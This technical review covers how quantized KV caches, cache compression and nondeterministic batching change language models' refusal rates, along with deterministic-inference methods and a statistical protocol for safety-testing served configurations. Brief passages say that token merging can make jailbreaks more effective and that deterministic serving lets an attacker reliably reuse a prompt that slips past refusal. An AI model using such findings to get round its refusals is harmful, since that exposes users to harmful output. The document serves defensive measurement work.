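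In a shorter version of their paper, Xu and colleagues call cache quantization a "production default". vLLM, however, normally keeps the cache in the model's own precision, and an operator has to select FP8.

### Longer prompts and conversations

Two studies found little evidence that longer prompts lose more refusals, as would be expected if cache errors built up with length. Xu and colleagues placed 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before 100 harmful requests and used a 4-bit cache. Qwen2.5-7B lost 91% to 100% of its refusals at every length, while Mistral-7B lost between 1.5% and 13.8%, with no upward trend. Kadadekar tested the two Llama models from 256 to 2,048 tokens and found no growing gap between FP8 and 16-bit caches.

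These tests lengthen the prompt but keep the reply short. They don't cover reasoning models that write thousands of tokens from a quantized cache before refusing or complying. In accuracy tests of 2-bit caches, some of the largest losses occurred when reasoning models wrote outputs of this length.

There is little evidence on conversations. In 12 scripted conversations that end in a harmful request, Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 of its 8 refusals with a 4-bit cache and Mistral-7B lost none of its 6. Six refusals are too few to show that Mistral-7B is "fully robust", as the paper calls it, because a model that loses 15.2% of its refusals would still keep all six about 37% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B's 75% loss is also no higher than its loss on single requests. Kadadekar tested 100 five-turn conversations with FP8 and found 6 flips in Llama-3.2-1B, 5 of them towards less safe replies, and none in Llama-3.2-3B.

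Other methods shrink the cache by deleting or merging tokens instead of rounding the cached values. Their results don't transfer directly to quantization, but one study shows that a measured fall in refusals can depend on how refusals are detected. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put about 2,000 tokens of filler before 200 harmful requests and deleted 70% of the cache. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate appeared to fall from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by matching refusal phrases. A trained classifier found no fall, and a human reader agreed with the classifier in 53 of the 56 cases where the two methods disagreed. The model was still refusing, but in unusual words. On HarmBench's own prompts, the classifier did record a fall, from 97.0% to 92.5%.

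Deletion can also remove instructions a developer relies on. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) reports that models soon ignore some system-prompt instructions completely while still following others. Merging tokens can make human-written jailbreaks more successful, according to *When Efficiency Meets Safety* (2026), although compression can also defeat attacks automatically optimised against the full cache.

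### Channels, outliers and layers

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to where refusal sits among the cache's channels. They propose three patterns:

- **Outliers crush safety.** Refusal depends on ordinary channels, which lose their detail because they share a scale with an outlier.
- **Outliers carry safety.** Refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves. The shared scale already suits them, so giving each channel its own scale hardly helps.
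- **Safety is spread over many layers.** Each layer contributes a little damage, so repairing one layer is not enough.

To tell the first two apart, they round a single layer in two ways, once with one scale for the whole layer and once with a scale for each channel. The Per-Channel Reduction, or PCR, is the share of the lost refusals that the finer scales prevent:

$$\text{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with one scale per channel}}{\text{loss with one scale per layer}}$$

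In Qwen2.5-7B's first layer at 3 bits, the shared scale flipped 33 of 48 refusals and separate scales flipped 15, so the PCR is $1 - 15/33 = 54.5\%$.

A similar formula applies to the rounding error. If the channels that refusal depends on have ranges $R_c$ and the widest channel in the layer has range $R$, separate scales remove a fraction

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } R_c^2}{R^2}$$

of the squared error in those channels. With ranges of 5 and 50, separate scales remove 99% of it. With 45 and 50, they remove only 19%.

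The evidence fits the first pattern best. None of the eleven models had a PCR below 30%, the paper's threshold for the second pattern. The paper sometimes assigns Qwen2.5-7B to the second pattern, but on AdvBench, rounding only the ordinary channels of that model's first layer removed 75.1% of refusals, while rounding only the outlier channels removed 16.1%. At 4 bits, rounding only the model's keys removed 92.2% of refusals, while rounding only its values removed 0.6%.

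The third pattern may partly be churn. Safety in Yi-1.5-9B seemed to be spread over 33 of its 48 layers, because rounding any one of them flipped more than 10% of the model's refusals on the 63-prompt set. But that set had only about 34 refusals, so four flips exceed 10%. On AdvBench, rounding a single layer never flipped more than 5.9% of refusals. In Mistral-7B, rounding any one layer flipped at least 3.7% of refusals, as we would also expect from any small disturbance to a model with many borderline requests.

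The paper also states that the part of the activations that controls refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the activations as a whole. It calculates this vulnerability as $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the refusal signal per dimension relative to the average. But the researchers did not measure $\alpha$; they chose values between 0.001 and 0.01 to match the results. They did measure how much of the rounding error pointed along the refusal direction, and found 8.2 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B. Most of that difference comes from Qwen's total error, which was 4.5 times as large.

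### The four-step diagnosis

Xu and colleagues turn these ideas into a procedure that takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model:

1. Round one layer at a time to the planned precision, send at least 50 prompts, and find the layer that loses the most refusals.
2. Count the layers that lose more than 10% and more than 20%.
3. Compute the PCR for the worst layer, using 20 prompts, or more if the estimate is uncertain.
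4. Choose a repair. Below 30%, keep the worst layers in 16 bits. Above 70% with few affected layers, give every group of 64 channels its own scale. In other cases, combine the two.

They report that the PCR indicated the right kind of repair for all nine main models, but they derived the thresholds from models in the same study, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Qwen2.5-7B's PCR was 54.5% on the 63-prompt set, but 70.6% on the 20 calibration prompts and 74.2% on AdvBench. Since the model has only two badly affected layers, either of the higher figures would mean using groups of 64 channels. That repair barely helps this model, reducing its loss from 90.3% to 88.2%.

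A better test used OLMo-2-7B, from a model family not used to develop the method. The first 20 prompts produced no flips, so the researchers used all 63 and got a PCR of 100%. Following the procedure, they then used groups of 64 channels, which reduced the loss from 58.0% to zero on 200 new AdvBench requests.

The PCR is worse at predicting how much a different quantization method will help. The table shows the share of AdvBench refusals lost at 2 bits with one scale per token, with KIVI, and with a Hadamard rotation before rounding.

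| Model | PCR | One scale per token | KIVI | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 91.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 87.5% | 85.3% | 66.4% | not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 76.9% | 80.2% | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 75.0% | 41.6% | 1.2% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 17.6% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.5% | 80.2% | 62.1% | 92.4% |

DeepSeek-7B has the second-highest PCR but gains about as little from KIVI as Qwen2.5-7B. The choice of method still matters, because at 4 bits KIVI cut Qwen2.5-7B's loss from 90.3% to 13.8%. Much of that model's collapse therefore comes from using one scale per token. Muller and colleagues tested the accuracy of their newer method, KVarN, but not its effect on refusal.

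### What the repairs recover and what they cost

The repairs reduced the loss in all nine main models.

| Model | Cache bits | Repair | Lost before | Lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | First 2 layers in 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | Groups of 64 | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | Groups of 64 | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | Groups of 64 | 51.6% | 7.6% |
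| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | First 15 layers in 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | Groups of 64 | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | Groups of 64 | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | Groups of 64 | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | Groups of 64 | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The headline recovery of 97.8% is for Qwen2.5-7B, since $1 - 1.9/90.3$ is about 0.98. Keeping more layers in 16 bits does not always preserve more refusals. The model lost 0.6% of its refusals with the first three layers in 16 bits and 5.8% with the first four, so an operator has to try several settings.

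The paper understates the memory that these repairs need. It gives the extra memory for Qwen2.5-7B as 7%, which is the share of layers protected (2 of 28). But a protected layer takes four times as much space as a 4-bit one, so the average is

$$\frac{2 \times 16 + 26 \times 4}{28} \approx 4.86 \text{ bits}$$

or 21% more than a plain 4-bit cache. That is still a good exchange for a model that otherwise breaks down. The groups of 64 also cost more than the stated 3%, since a 16-bit scale for every 64 numbers adds a quarter of a bit to each, or 12.5% of a 2-bit cache.

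For Phi-3.5-mini, the repair is worse than a plain 4-bit or 8-bit cache. Keeping 15 of its 32 layers in 16 bits and the rest in 3 gives an average of 9.1 bits. A plain 4-bit cache takes less than half as much memory and lost fewer refusals (4.8% compared with 6.9%). A plain 8-bit cache is also smaller than the repaired one and lost only 0.6%.

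## Making inference deterministic, and what it costs

Engineers can stop batching and caching from changing a reply, but doing so usually slows the server. The methods differ in what they guarantee, so it helps to start with a precise goal.

Qin and colleagues define one formally. They fix a configuration $W$, which covers the model's weights, the number formats, and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a result. A run $T$ of the server handles many requests, and $\text{view}_r(T)$ is its output for request $r$ alone, meaning the logits and the chosen token at each position. The server is deterministic if any two runs $T_1$ and $T_2$ under $W$, with requests $r_1$ and $r_2$ that have the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler, satisfy

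$$\text{view}_{r_1}(T_1) \preceq \text{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \quad\text{or}\quad \text{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \preceq \text{view}_{r_1}(T_1)$$

where $\preceq$ means that the first list is identical to the beginning of the second. The lists may differ in length because one run may have stopped earlier. When a request arrives, the server may hold any other requests and any cached text, so the definition covers batch size, chunk length and cache reuse together.

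The logits must match in every bit, which is stricter than requiring the same tokens, because two runs can produce the same tokens from slightly different logits.

### Batch-invariant kernels

The most widely used method makes each kernel add a token's numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations that add up many numbers:

- In normalisation, one core always computes a token's whole sum, even if other cores are idle.
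- In matrix products, the kernel uses the same tile size and matrix instruction for every batch and never splits a sum among cores.
- In attention, the server writes new keys and values into the cache first, so the kernel reads old and new tokens as one sequence. The kernel then cuts that sequence into parts of a fixed size.

Fixing the number of parts would not be enough. If a kernel always uses four parts, each covers 250 tokens when the server generates the token after a 1,000-token text. If the server later prefills a 1,200-token prompt that begins with the same text, each part covers 300 tokens, so the sums for token 1,000 are grouped differently. With parts of 256 tokens, the boundaries come after tokens 256, 512 and 768 in both cases.

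Chunked prefill can still cut through a part. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens each, parts of 2,048 tokens and a limit of 8,192 tokens per chunk. The scheduler would normally fill the first chunk with all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, cutting the second prompt's second part after 144 tokens. SGLang's deterministic mode instead ends the chunk after the second prompt's first 2,048 tokens and leaves the next part for the following chunk.

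For random sampling, SGLang uses the request's seed to compute a random number for each candidate token, adds that number to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. Other requests in the batch cannot affect these random numbers, so the same logits and seed give the same token.

In the 2025 demonstration by Thinking Machines, vLLM normally took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B. With batch-invariant kernels it took 55 seconds, or 42 after the attention kernel was improved. LMSYS reported that deterministic inference in SGLang took 24% to 46% longer with the two faster attention libraries, and 34% longer on average. LMSYS compared this with the 62% increase from 26 to 42 seconds in the Thinking Machines test, but the two tests used different workloads.

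Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode lowered throughput by 24% to 36%, so the same work took 32% to 56% longer. Much of the slowdown comes from matrix multiplication. In their test on an H100, NVIDIA's cuBLAS library reached 527 trillion operations per second, while the batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion. Thinking Machines had reported a loss of only about 20% in its own comparison.

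Every request in a batch slows down, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and got a total of 931 tokens per second in the normal mode. When one request needed determinism, all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to 415 tokens per second.

### Higher precision

Computing in FP32 still lets the order of addition vary, but it makes the resulting differences so small that they rarely change a token. Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each weight matrix to FP32 just before using it. All the arithmetic runs in FP32, but only one matrix at a time takes up the extra space. This cuts memory use by 34% compared with full FP32.

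Neither FP32 nor LayerCast guarantees identical replies. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, replies still differed on 2.2% of the problems in FP32 and on under 3.4% with LayerCast.

LayerCast saves memory, but it is slow. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found that it took 2.3 to 4.7 times as long as ordinary BF16 on five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, run in batches of eight on an NVIDIA A6000.

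### Checking tokens after generating them

Most tokens come out the same whatever the batch size, so a server can generate them quickly and correct the few that differ. Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, works as follows:

1. It prefills the prompt without mixing in arbitrary other requests, which makes the first token repeatable.
2. It generates a short run of further tokens with the normal fast kernels, in whatever batch the server has.
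3. A verifier passes these tokens through the same model again, all at once. It always processes the same number of tokens, adding dummies if necessary, so the order of addition stays fixed.
4. The server keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the verifier's token at that point, and discards the rest.
5. It replaces the cached keys and values with the verifier's and continues from there.

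Suppose the fast kernels produce tokens A, B and C, and the verifier also produces A but then produces D instead of B. The server sends A and D to the user and continues from D. Every check yields at least one new token, so the reply cannot get stuck.

Checking only a few tokens at a time uses the GPU inefficiently, but checking more means throwing away more work after a disagreement. In one test of live traffic, the server recomputed 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46.4% when it checked 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short runs from several requests together, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

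LLM-42 skips the check for requests that don't need determinism. In the test with 11 requests, it produced 911 tokens per second, almost as many as the normal mode. When every request needed determinism, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one of the offline workloads.

LLM-42 cannot reuse cached prefixes across the turns of a conversation or across requests, because its prefill and its verifier add numbers in different orders. For chatbots and coding agents, recomputing the conversation so far could take far more computation than the verification.

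MarginGate tries to avoid most of the checking. It looks at the top-two margin $m$ after each token and calls a deterministic verifier only if

$$m < \tau$$

for a threshold $\tau$ chosen separately for each model. If the verifier picks a different token, the server uses that token and replaces its key and value. It leaves earlier cache entries alone, because Chu and colleagues found that their numerical errors did not grow before the first token flip.

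They raised $\tau$ until every test reply on MATH500 matched a reference reply. The table gives the resulting thresholds and the extra time compared with BF16.

| Model | Threshold | Tokens checked | Extra time, MarginGate | Extra time, LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 18.6% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
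| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 29.2% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 49.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

Batching changed only about 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens, so most checks find nothing to correct. For the reasoning model, MarginGate took longer to check half the tokens than LLM-42 took to check all of them, partly because MarginGate's prototype restarts generation after each correction. MarginGate's advantage over LLM-42 also shrinks on ordinary chat prompts, where Llama-3.1-8B took 39.4% longer with MarginGate and 44.6% longer with LLM-42.

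MarginGate's guarantee is also weaker. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 120 replies per threshold, and even 120 matches out of 120 would allow a failure rate of about 2.5%. The method covers only greedy decoding, and it does not meet Qin's definition because the unchecked logits keep their batch-dependent errors.

### The same order on any number of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels do not make one GPU agree with four, because splitting a weight matrix among GPUs regroups its sums. Zhang and colleagues solve this by arranging every such sum as a fixed tree of pairs. If $p_1$ to $p_8$ are the partial sums from eight slices of a matrix product, the server always computes

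$$\big((p_1+p_2)+(p_3+p_4)\big)+\big((p_5+p_6)+(p_7+p_8)\big)$$

A single GPU can compute the whole expression. With two GPUs, each computes one half, and with four, each computes one of the inner pairs. The brackets stay in the same place, so the rounding is the same.

Combined with batch-invariant kernels, this produced one reply per problem across all 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count, whereas Qwen3-8B in ordinary BF16 had produced 12 different replies on AIME. It also made the token probabilities in vLLM exactly match those in a separate training program.

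On four GPUs, using batch-invariant kernels and the tree together took 22% to 63% longer than ordinary BF16. The batch-invariant kernels added 10 to 33 percentage points and the tree another 5 to 30. Zhang and colleagues describe their kernels as unoptimised, so the slowdown could shrink.

vLLM has a more limited solution. According to the documentation page vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its batch-invariant mode now adds the GPUs' contributions in a fixed order. That removes the effect of batch size for a given number of GPUs, but it does not make two GPUs agree with eight.

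### A cached value must equal a recomputed one

Qin and colleagues built their own server, Vosti, around a rule about the cache. Let $\text{kv}[s]$ be the key and value stored in slot $s$ for position $p$ of a text $h$. The rule is

$$\text{kv}[s] = f_{\text{KV}}(W, h, p)$$

where $f_{\text{KV}}$ is the result of computing the text up to that position from an empty cache. If this always holds, a reply cannot depend on whether the server reused a prefix or recomputed it.

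Vosti chooses its kernels and tile sizes at start-up and never changes them in response to load. It uses hashes to find cached text that might match a prompt, then compares the tokens before reusing any of it. Requests can share finished cache pages but cannot overwrite them.

The proof that the server follows the rule has two parts. The first covers the scheduler and the cache, and works by induction. An empty cache satisfies the rule. If the rule holds before a step, the step reads correct values, so the values it computes are also correct. It writes them only into slots that no other request is using, so the rule still holds afterwards. A program called Verus checks this argument.

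That argument assumes that each kernel gives a token the same result in any batch, which the second part proves. For a matrix product, a checker verifies that a row goes through the same operations, in the same order, on the same numbers, whether it is run alone or with many other rows. A similar proof for attention shows that a token gets the same result in prefill and in decode.

The proof of the scheduler and cache is about 65,000 lines long, compared with 14,000 for the code it covers, and a computer checks it in under a minute. The proof does not cover the compiler, the GPU itself or the link between the two parts, and it assumes that the data attention reads contains no infinite or invalid numbers. Vosti currently runs on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models or models with a recurrent state.

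On an H200, Vosti generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but was slower at prefill. In simulated agent sessions, which were mostly decoding, it finished 1.1 to 2.2 times as fast as that mode. It was still slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the normal modes of both vLLM and SGLang.

### How well the production modes work

Qin and colleagues also tested the deterministic modes of vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 in BF16. They tried each mode with FlashAttention 3's attention kernels and with attention kernels written in Triton, a programming language for GPUs. The table shows how many pairs of logit vectors matched in every bit.

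| Server and attention kernels | Model | Batch, of 296 | Chunk size, of 90 | Decode or prefill, of 384 | Prefix reuse, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | Llama-3.1-8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | Llama-3.1-8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | Llama-3.1-8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | Llama-3.1-8B | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | Gemma 3 4B | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
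| vLLM, Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | Gemma 3 4B | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | both | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

On Llama, vLLM's deterministic mode matched on every pair. On Gemma, it failed even the batch test, although it did better than vLLM's normal mode, which matched on only 70 of the 296 pairs.

Many of Gemma's layers, unlike Llama's, attend only to a window of recent tokens. In both servers, FlashAttention 3 uses the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether it needs to apply that window, and the result also changes how it groups the sums. One long request can therefore alter the arithmetic for a short one. In vLLM's Triton kernels, a block of tokens that the model should ignore can also affect later rounding.

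SGLang's Triton kernels failed the decode test on Llama because they use different algorithms for prefill and decode. The failure matters whenever a server may either reuse a reply's cached keys or recompute them. SGLang's documentation page *Deterministic Inference* lists prefix caching as compatible with these kernels, but one of the 14 prefix tests on Llama showed a difference.

A mismatch in the logits need not change the reply. Qin and colleagues don't think the mismatches are necessarily bugs, since vLLM guarantees only that a reply won't depend on batch size or the order of requests. Gemma 3 is also not on vLLM's list of validated models. For a model with window attention that is on the list, the developers left out the test that compares decode with prefill.

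### Quantized weights and quantized caches

vLLM's mode works with some quantized weights. The models that vLLM lists as validated include 4-bit AWQ builds of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and an FP8 build of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The mode is still in beta. In an earlier version of the page, vLLM required a recent NVIDIA data-centre GPU, but the mode now also runs on older NVIDIA GPUs and on some from AMD and Intel. A list of planned work, vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), includes support for NVFP4 weights under "nice to have", and no NVFP4 build is among the validated models.

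SGLang does not specify which quantized weights its deterministic mode supports. Zhang and colleagues leave quantized formats to future work, and the published tests of MarginGate and Vosti used BF16.

Neither server's page on determinism guarantees support for quantized KV caches. SGLang requires a BF16 cache for one set of AMD kernels. SGLang's *Attention Backend* page lists FlashInfer as able to read an FP8 cache but not a 4-bit one, though that page describes ordinary serving, not the deterministic mode.

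Inference can still be deterministic when the cache is quantized. However, fixing the order of addition does not control the quantization scales, so if a batch shared one activation scale, other users' text would still affect the values computed for a given user.

A quantized cache can also break Vosti's rule. If attention uses new keys before the server rounds them, the results depend on the chunk boundaries, even when every kernel adds in a fixed order. An operator who wants both a quantized cache and repeatable replies would therefore have to test them together.

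### Repeatable does not mean unchanged

Determinism does not guarantee correct answers. Qin and colleagues point out that a server whose logits were always zero would satisfy their definition of determinism.

Deterministic inference methods cannot undo the effects of quantization. Batch-invariant kernels removed the label flips in Kadadekar's rerun because batching had caused them, but rounded weights are part of the fixed configuration $W$, so a deterministic server reproduces their effects exactly. In Kaya's experiments, repeated runs of the same weights already gave identical replies, yet the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B had a jailbreak compliance rate 10 percentage points lower than the original's.

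If a model is almost equally likely to refuse a request or answer it, a deterministic server's fixed order of addition decides the outcome arbitrarily. Everyone who sends that exact prompt with the same settings gets the same result, so an attacker who finds a prompt that works can count on it working again.

The outcome can still change when the operator replaces the hardware or updates the software. Thinking Machines notes that the same matrix product may give a different result on another GPU or another version of PyTorch, the library that runs it. Qin and colleagues likewise exclude changes in number format, kernel configuration, compiler and hardware from Vosti's guarantee. In deterministic mode, SGLang's default attention library is FlashAttention 3 on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, but FlashInfer or Triton on the newer Blackwell GPUs. Verma's tests of vLLM's normal mode showed that such a switch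 can change many replies.

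## Testing safety on the configuration that is served

Changing the kernel, GPU or cache format can change many replies, so a safety result applies only to the configuration that produced it. Kadadekar therefore advises operators to test refusal on the exact setup that will serve users, starting with quantization because it has much larger effects than batching.

### What to record

A test is repeatable only if the tester writes down everything that can change the numbers.

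| Part of the configuration | Details to record |
|---|---|
| Build | Hash of the weight files, format, group size, tool version, any sample text or importance matrix |
| KV cache | Format of keys and values, source of the scales, any layers or recent tokens left unrounded |
| Software | Version of the serving engine and its libraries, attention and matrix kernels, deterministic mode on or off |
| Hardware | GPU type, number of GPUs, how they split the model |
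| Batching | Largest batch, chunk limit for prefill, load during the test |
| Cache state | Prefix reuse on or off, any second cache, whether the caches start empty |
| Decoding | Temperature and other sampling settings, seed, limit on reply length |
| Prompt | Chat template, system prompt, any date the template inserts, any filters |

Kaya identified each original model by part of a SHA-256 hash, a code that changes if any bit of the weight files changes. Kaya also sent prompts to llama.cpp as token numbers and checked that the server processed as many tokens as it received. For the test of batch-invariant kernels, Kadadekar recorded the versions of vLLM (0.19.1), PyTorch (2.10.0) and Triton (3.6.0), along with the GPU, the number format and the length limit. Kadadekar also kept the start-up logs, which, unlike a line in a settings file, confirm that the server loaded those kernels.

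Version numbers matter because a fault can be present in one version and absent in another. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how tool calls by Kimi K2, a large open model from Moonshot AI, failed on vLLM 0.11.0, although Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error. The post gives both the vLLM version and the revision of the model files, so other operators can check whether they run the same combination.

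### The paired test

The tester sends the same prompts to the evaluated configuration and the served one, and labels every reply. Only the discordant pairs, the prompts with different labels, show whether the rate has shifted. If $b$ prompts get a harmful reply only from the served configuration and $c$ only from the evaluated one, then over $N$ prompts

$$\text{churn} = \frac{b+c}{N}, \qquad \text{shift} = \frac{b-c}{N}$$

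If the change of configuration favours neither side, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often $n = b+c$ fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed pairs:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=\max(b,c)}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

When $b=c$, $p$ is 1. With ten discordant pairs, a split of 8 to 2 gives $p = 0.11$, which is weak evidence, and a split of 9 to 1 gives $p = 0.02$. Kaya's main result for Qwen2.5-3B was a split of 68 to 33, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

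Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* because they ask only whether a model's accuracy has fallen. For refusal, a two-sided test is safer because a quantized model can also start refusing harmless requests. The prompts should therefore include harmless requests that sound dangerous, as well as some ordinary questions to show whether the model has become worse in general.

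A test with too few prompts can miss a real shift, so finding no significant shift does not show that the two configurations behave alike. To show that they do, the tester chooses an equivalence margin in advance and checks that the confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within it. Kaya used a margin of 5 points either way and a 90% confidence interval. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B passed in the forced-start test, with a shift of 0.0 and an interval from −3.0 to +3.0. The human labels covered fewer pairs and gave an interval from −9.1 to +10.7, which was too wide to establish equivalence.

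A 5-point margin is too wide when harmful replies are rare. With no forced opening, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 1.6% to 4.3% after quantization. The 95% interval for that rise, 1.2 to 4.3 points, lies within the margin, so the quantized build would have counted as equivalent even though its rate of harmful replies had nearly tripled. A 1-point margin would suit such a model better, but testing against it requires many more prompts.

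### A comparison that should show nothing

The tester also needs a null comparison to measure how much the labels change when nothing important has changed. This could be, for example, a second run of the same build under normal load, or an 8-bit build next to a 4-bit one. Kübler and colleagues ran variants of Llama-3.1-8B on about 25,000 benchmark questions and compared each with the same BF16 baseline.

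| Variant | Scores that flipped | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Same setup, run again | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| A100 GPUs instead of H100s | 2.7% | +0.14 |
| FP8 build | 8.7% | +0.04 |
| FP8 cache and attention | 9.0% | −0.79 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 |

The FP8 build and the FP8 cache flipped almost the same share of scores, but only the cache lowered accuracy significantly. Both would have failed a 5% limit on churn and passed a 2-point limit on accuracy loss.

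Testing a third configuration, with the original weights in the new software, helps find the cause of a shift. If it matches the evaluated configuration, the rounding is responsible. Kübler and colleagues saw Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fall from 57% to 18% with 4-bit weights in vLLM. When they spot-checked the same weights in another program, the loss was much smaller, so they suspect a bug in vLLM.

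Someone should then read the discordant pairs without knowing which configuration wrote which reply, because judge errors can account for most apparent flips.

### How many prompts

Kübler and colleagues give a formula for the power of the test, the chance that it detects a real shift. Solving it for the number of prompts gives

$$N \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \times \text{churn}}{\text{shift}^2}$$

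For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96, and for 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. With 18% churn, as in two of Kaya's 4-bit builds, detecting a 5-point shift takes

$$N \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.18}{0.05^2} \approx 565$$

or about 560 prompts, nearly the same as the 562 in Kaya's forced-start test. The number grows quickly as the shift gets smaller.

| Churn | 5-point shift | 2-point shift | 1-point shift |
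|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 565 | 3,500 | 14,000 |
| 8% | 250 | 1,600 | 6,300 |
| 3% | impossible | 590 | 2,400 |

A shift cannot be larger than the churn. The exact test needs slightly more prompts than these approximate figures. If there is no real shift, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points at 18% churn takes about 620 prompts.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. With a different set of prompts for each configuration, detecting the same 5-point shift from an 80% refusal rate would take about 1,000 prompts per configuration.

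Batch effects are much rarer. At a flip rate of 0.16%, the chance of seeing at least one flip in $n$ prompts is

$$1 - (1-0.0016)^n$$

which reaches 95% at about 1,900 prompts. A single flip says nothing about direction. If two-thirds of flips went one way, the McNemar test would need about 68 of them for 80% power, and at this rate that means more than 40,000 prompts. For most operators it would be easier to rerun the prompts with batch-invariant kernels and see whether the flips disappear.

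Kübler and colleagues point out that prompts which never flip use compute but add no information to the test. They ran the original model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and kept the 6,807 that seemed likely to flip. These contained 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the FP8 cache. A safety tester could select borderline requests in the same way, but the shift measured on them would be larger than the shift across all requests. Plainly harmful requests are also worth keeping, since a badly damaged build may start answering those too.

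If users get randomly sampled replies, the test should also sample several replies per prompt. Each prompt's score is then the share of its replies that are harmful, so the McNemar test, which needs yes-or-no labels, no longer applies. Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test for such scores. It swaps the two configurations' scores on randomly chosen prompts, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one.

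### Long replies and several turns

A test of one-line requests and short replies can miss most of the error from a quantized cache, because the cache may leave recent tokens unrounded and errors can build up over a long reply. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a set of checks for companies that host Kimi models. The checks include competition mathematics problems as a long-output test, because they reveal cache bugs and quantization damage that short benchmarks miss.

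To test refusal, the tester can put the same harmful requests at the end of short and long conversations, using lengths common in the service's own traffic, and let the replies run to the normal limit. Both configurations need testing at every length, because a long context can weaken refusal even with an exact cache. The effect of cache rounding at a given length is the difference between the two configurations. Testing whether that effect grows with length requires comparing two such differences, each with its own sampling error. If the two errors are independent, detecting a 5-point growth at 18% churn takes about 1,130 prompts at each length, twice as many as detecting a 5-point difference at a single length.

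In a conversation, the two configurations may reply differently to the first message, which gives them different contexts for later turns. To avoid this, the tester can give both the same written transcript and compare only the last reply. This isolates the final decision, but the server then computes the earlier replies' keys during prefill instead of decode, so the cache differs slightly from the one a real conversation would leave. Letting each configuration write all its own replies is more realistic, but each conversation should then count as one pair because its turns are not independent.

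Small conversation tests can easily miss rare failures. If a quantized cache lost 5% of refusals, then to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss, a tester would need 59 conversations that the original model refuses. The conversation test by Xu and colleagues had far fewer.

### Why perplexity and quality scores cannot replace the test

Perplexity averages over every token, while a refusal can depend on one. Suppose that on 5% of harmful prompts the original model gives a refusal opening a probability of 60% and a compliant one 40%, and quantization reverses these figures. If the original's replies average 200 tokens and nothing else changes, their average log-probability per token falls by

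$$\frac{0.05 \times \ln(0.6/0.4)}{200} \approx 0.0001$$

which makes a typical token about 0.01% less probable. No ordinary perplexity check would notice. Under greedy decoding, however, the quantized model complies with all of those prompts, a shift of 5 points. In practice perplexity tests usually run on encyclopedia text, which contains no refusals at all.

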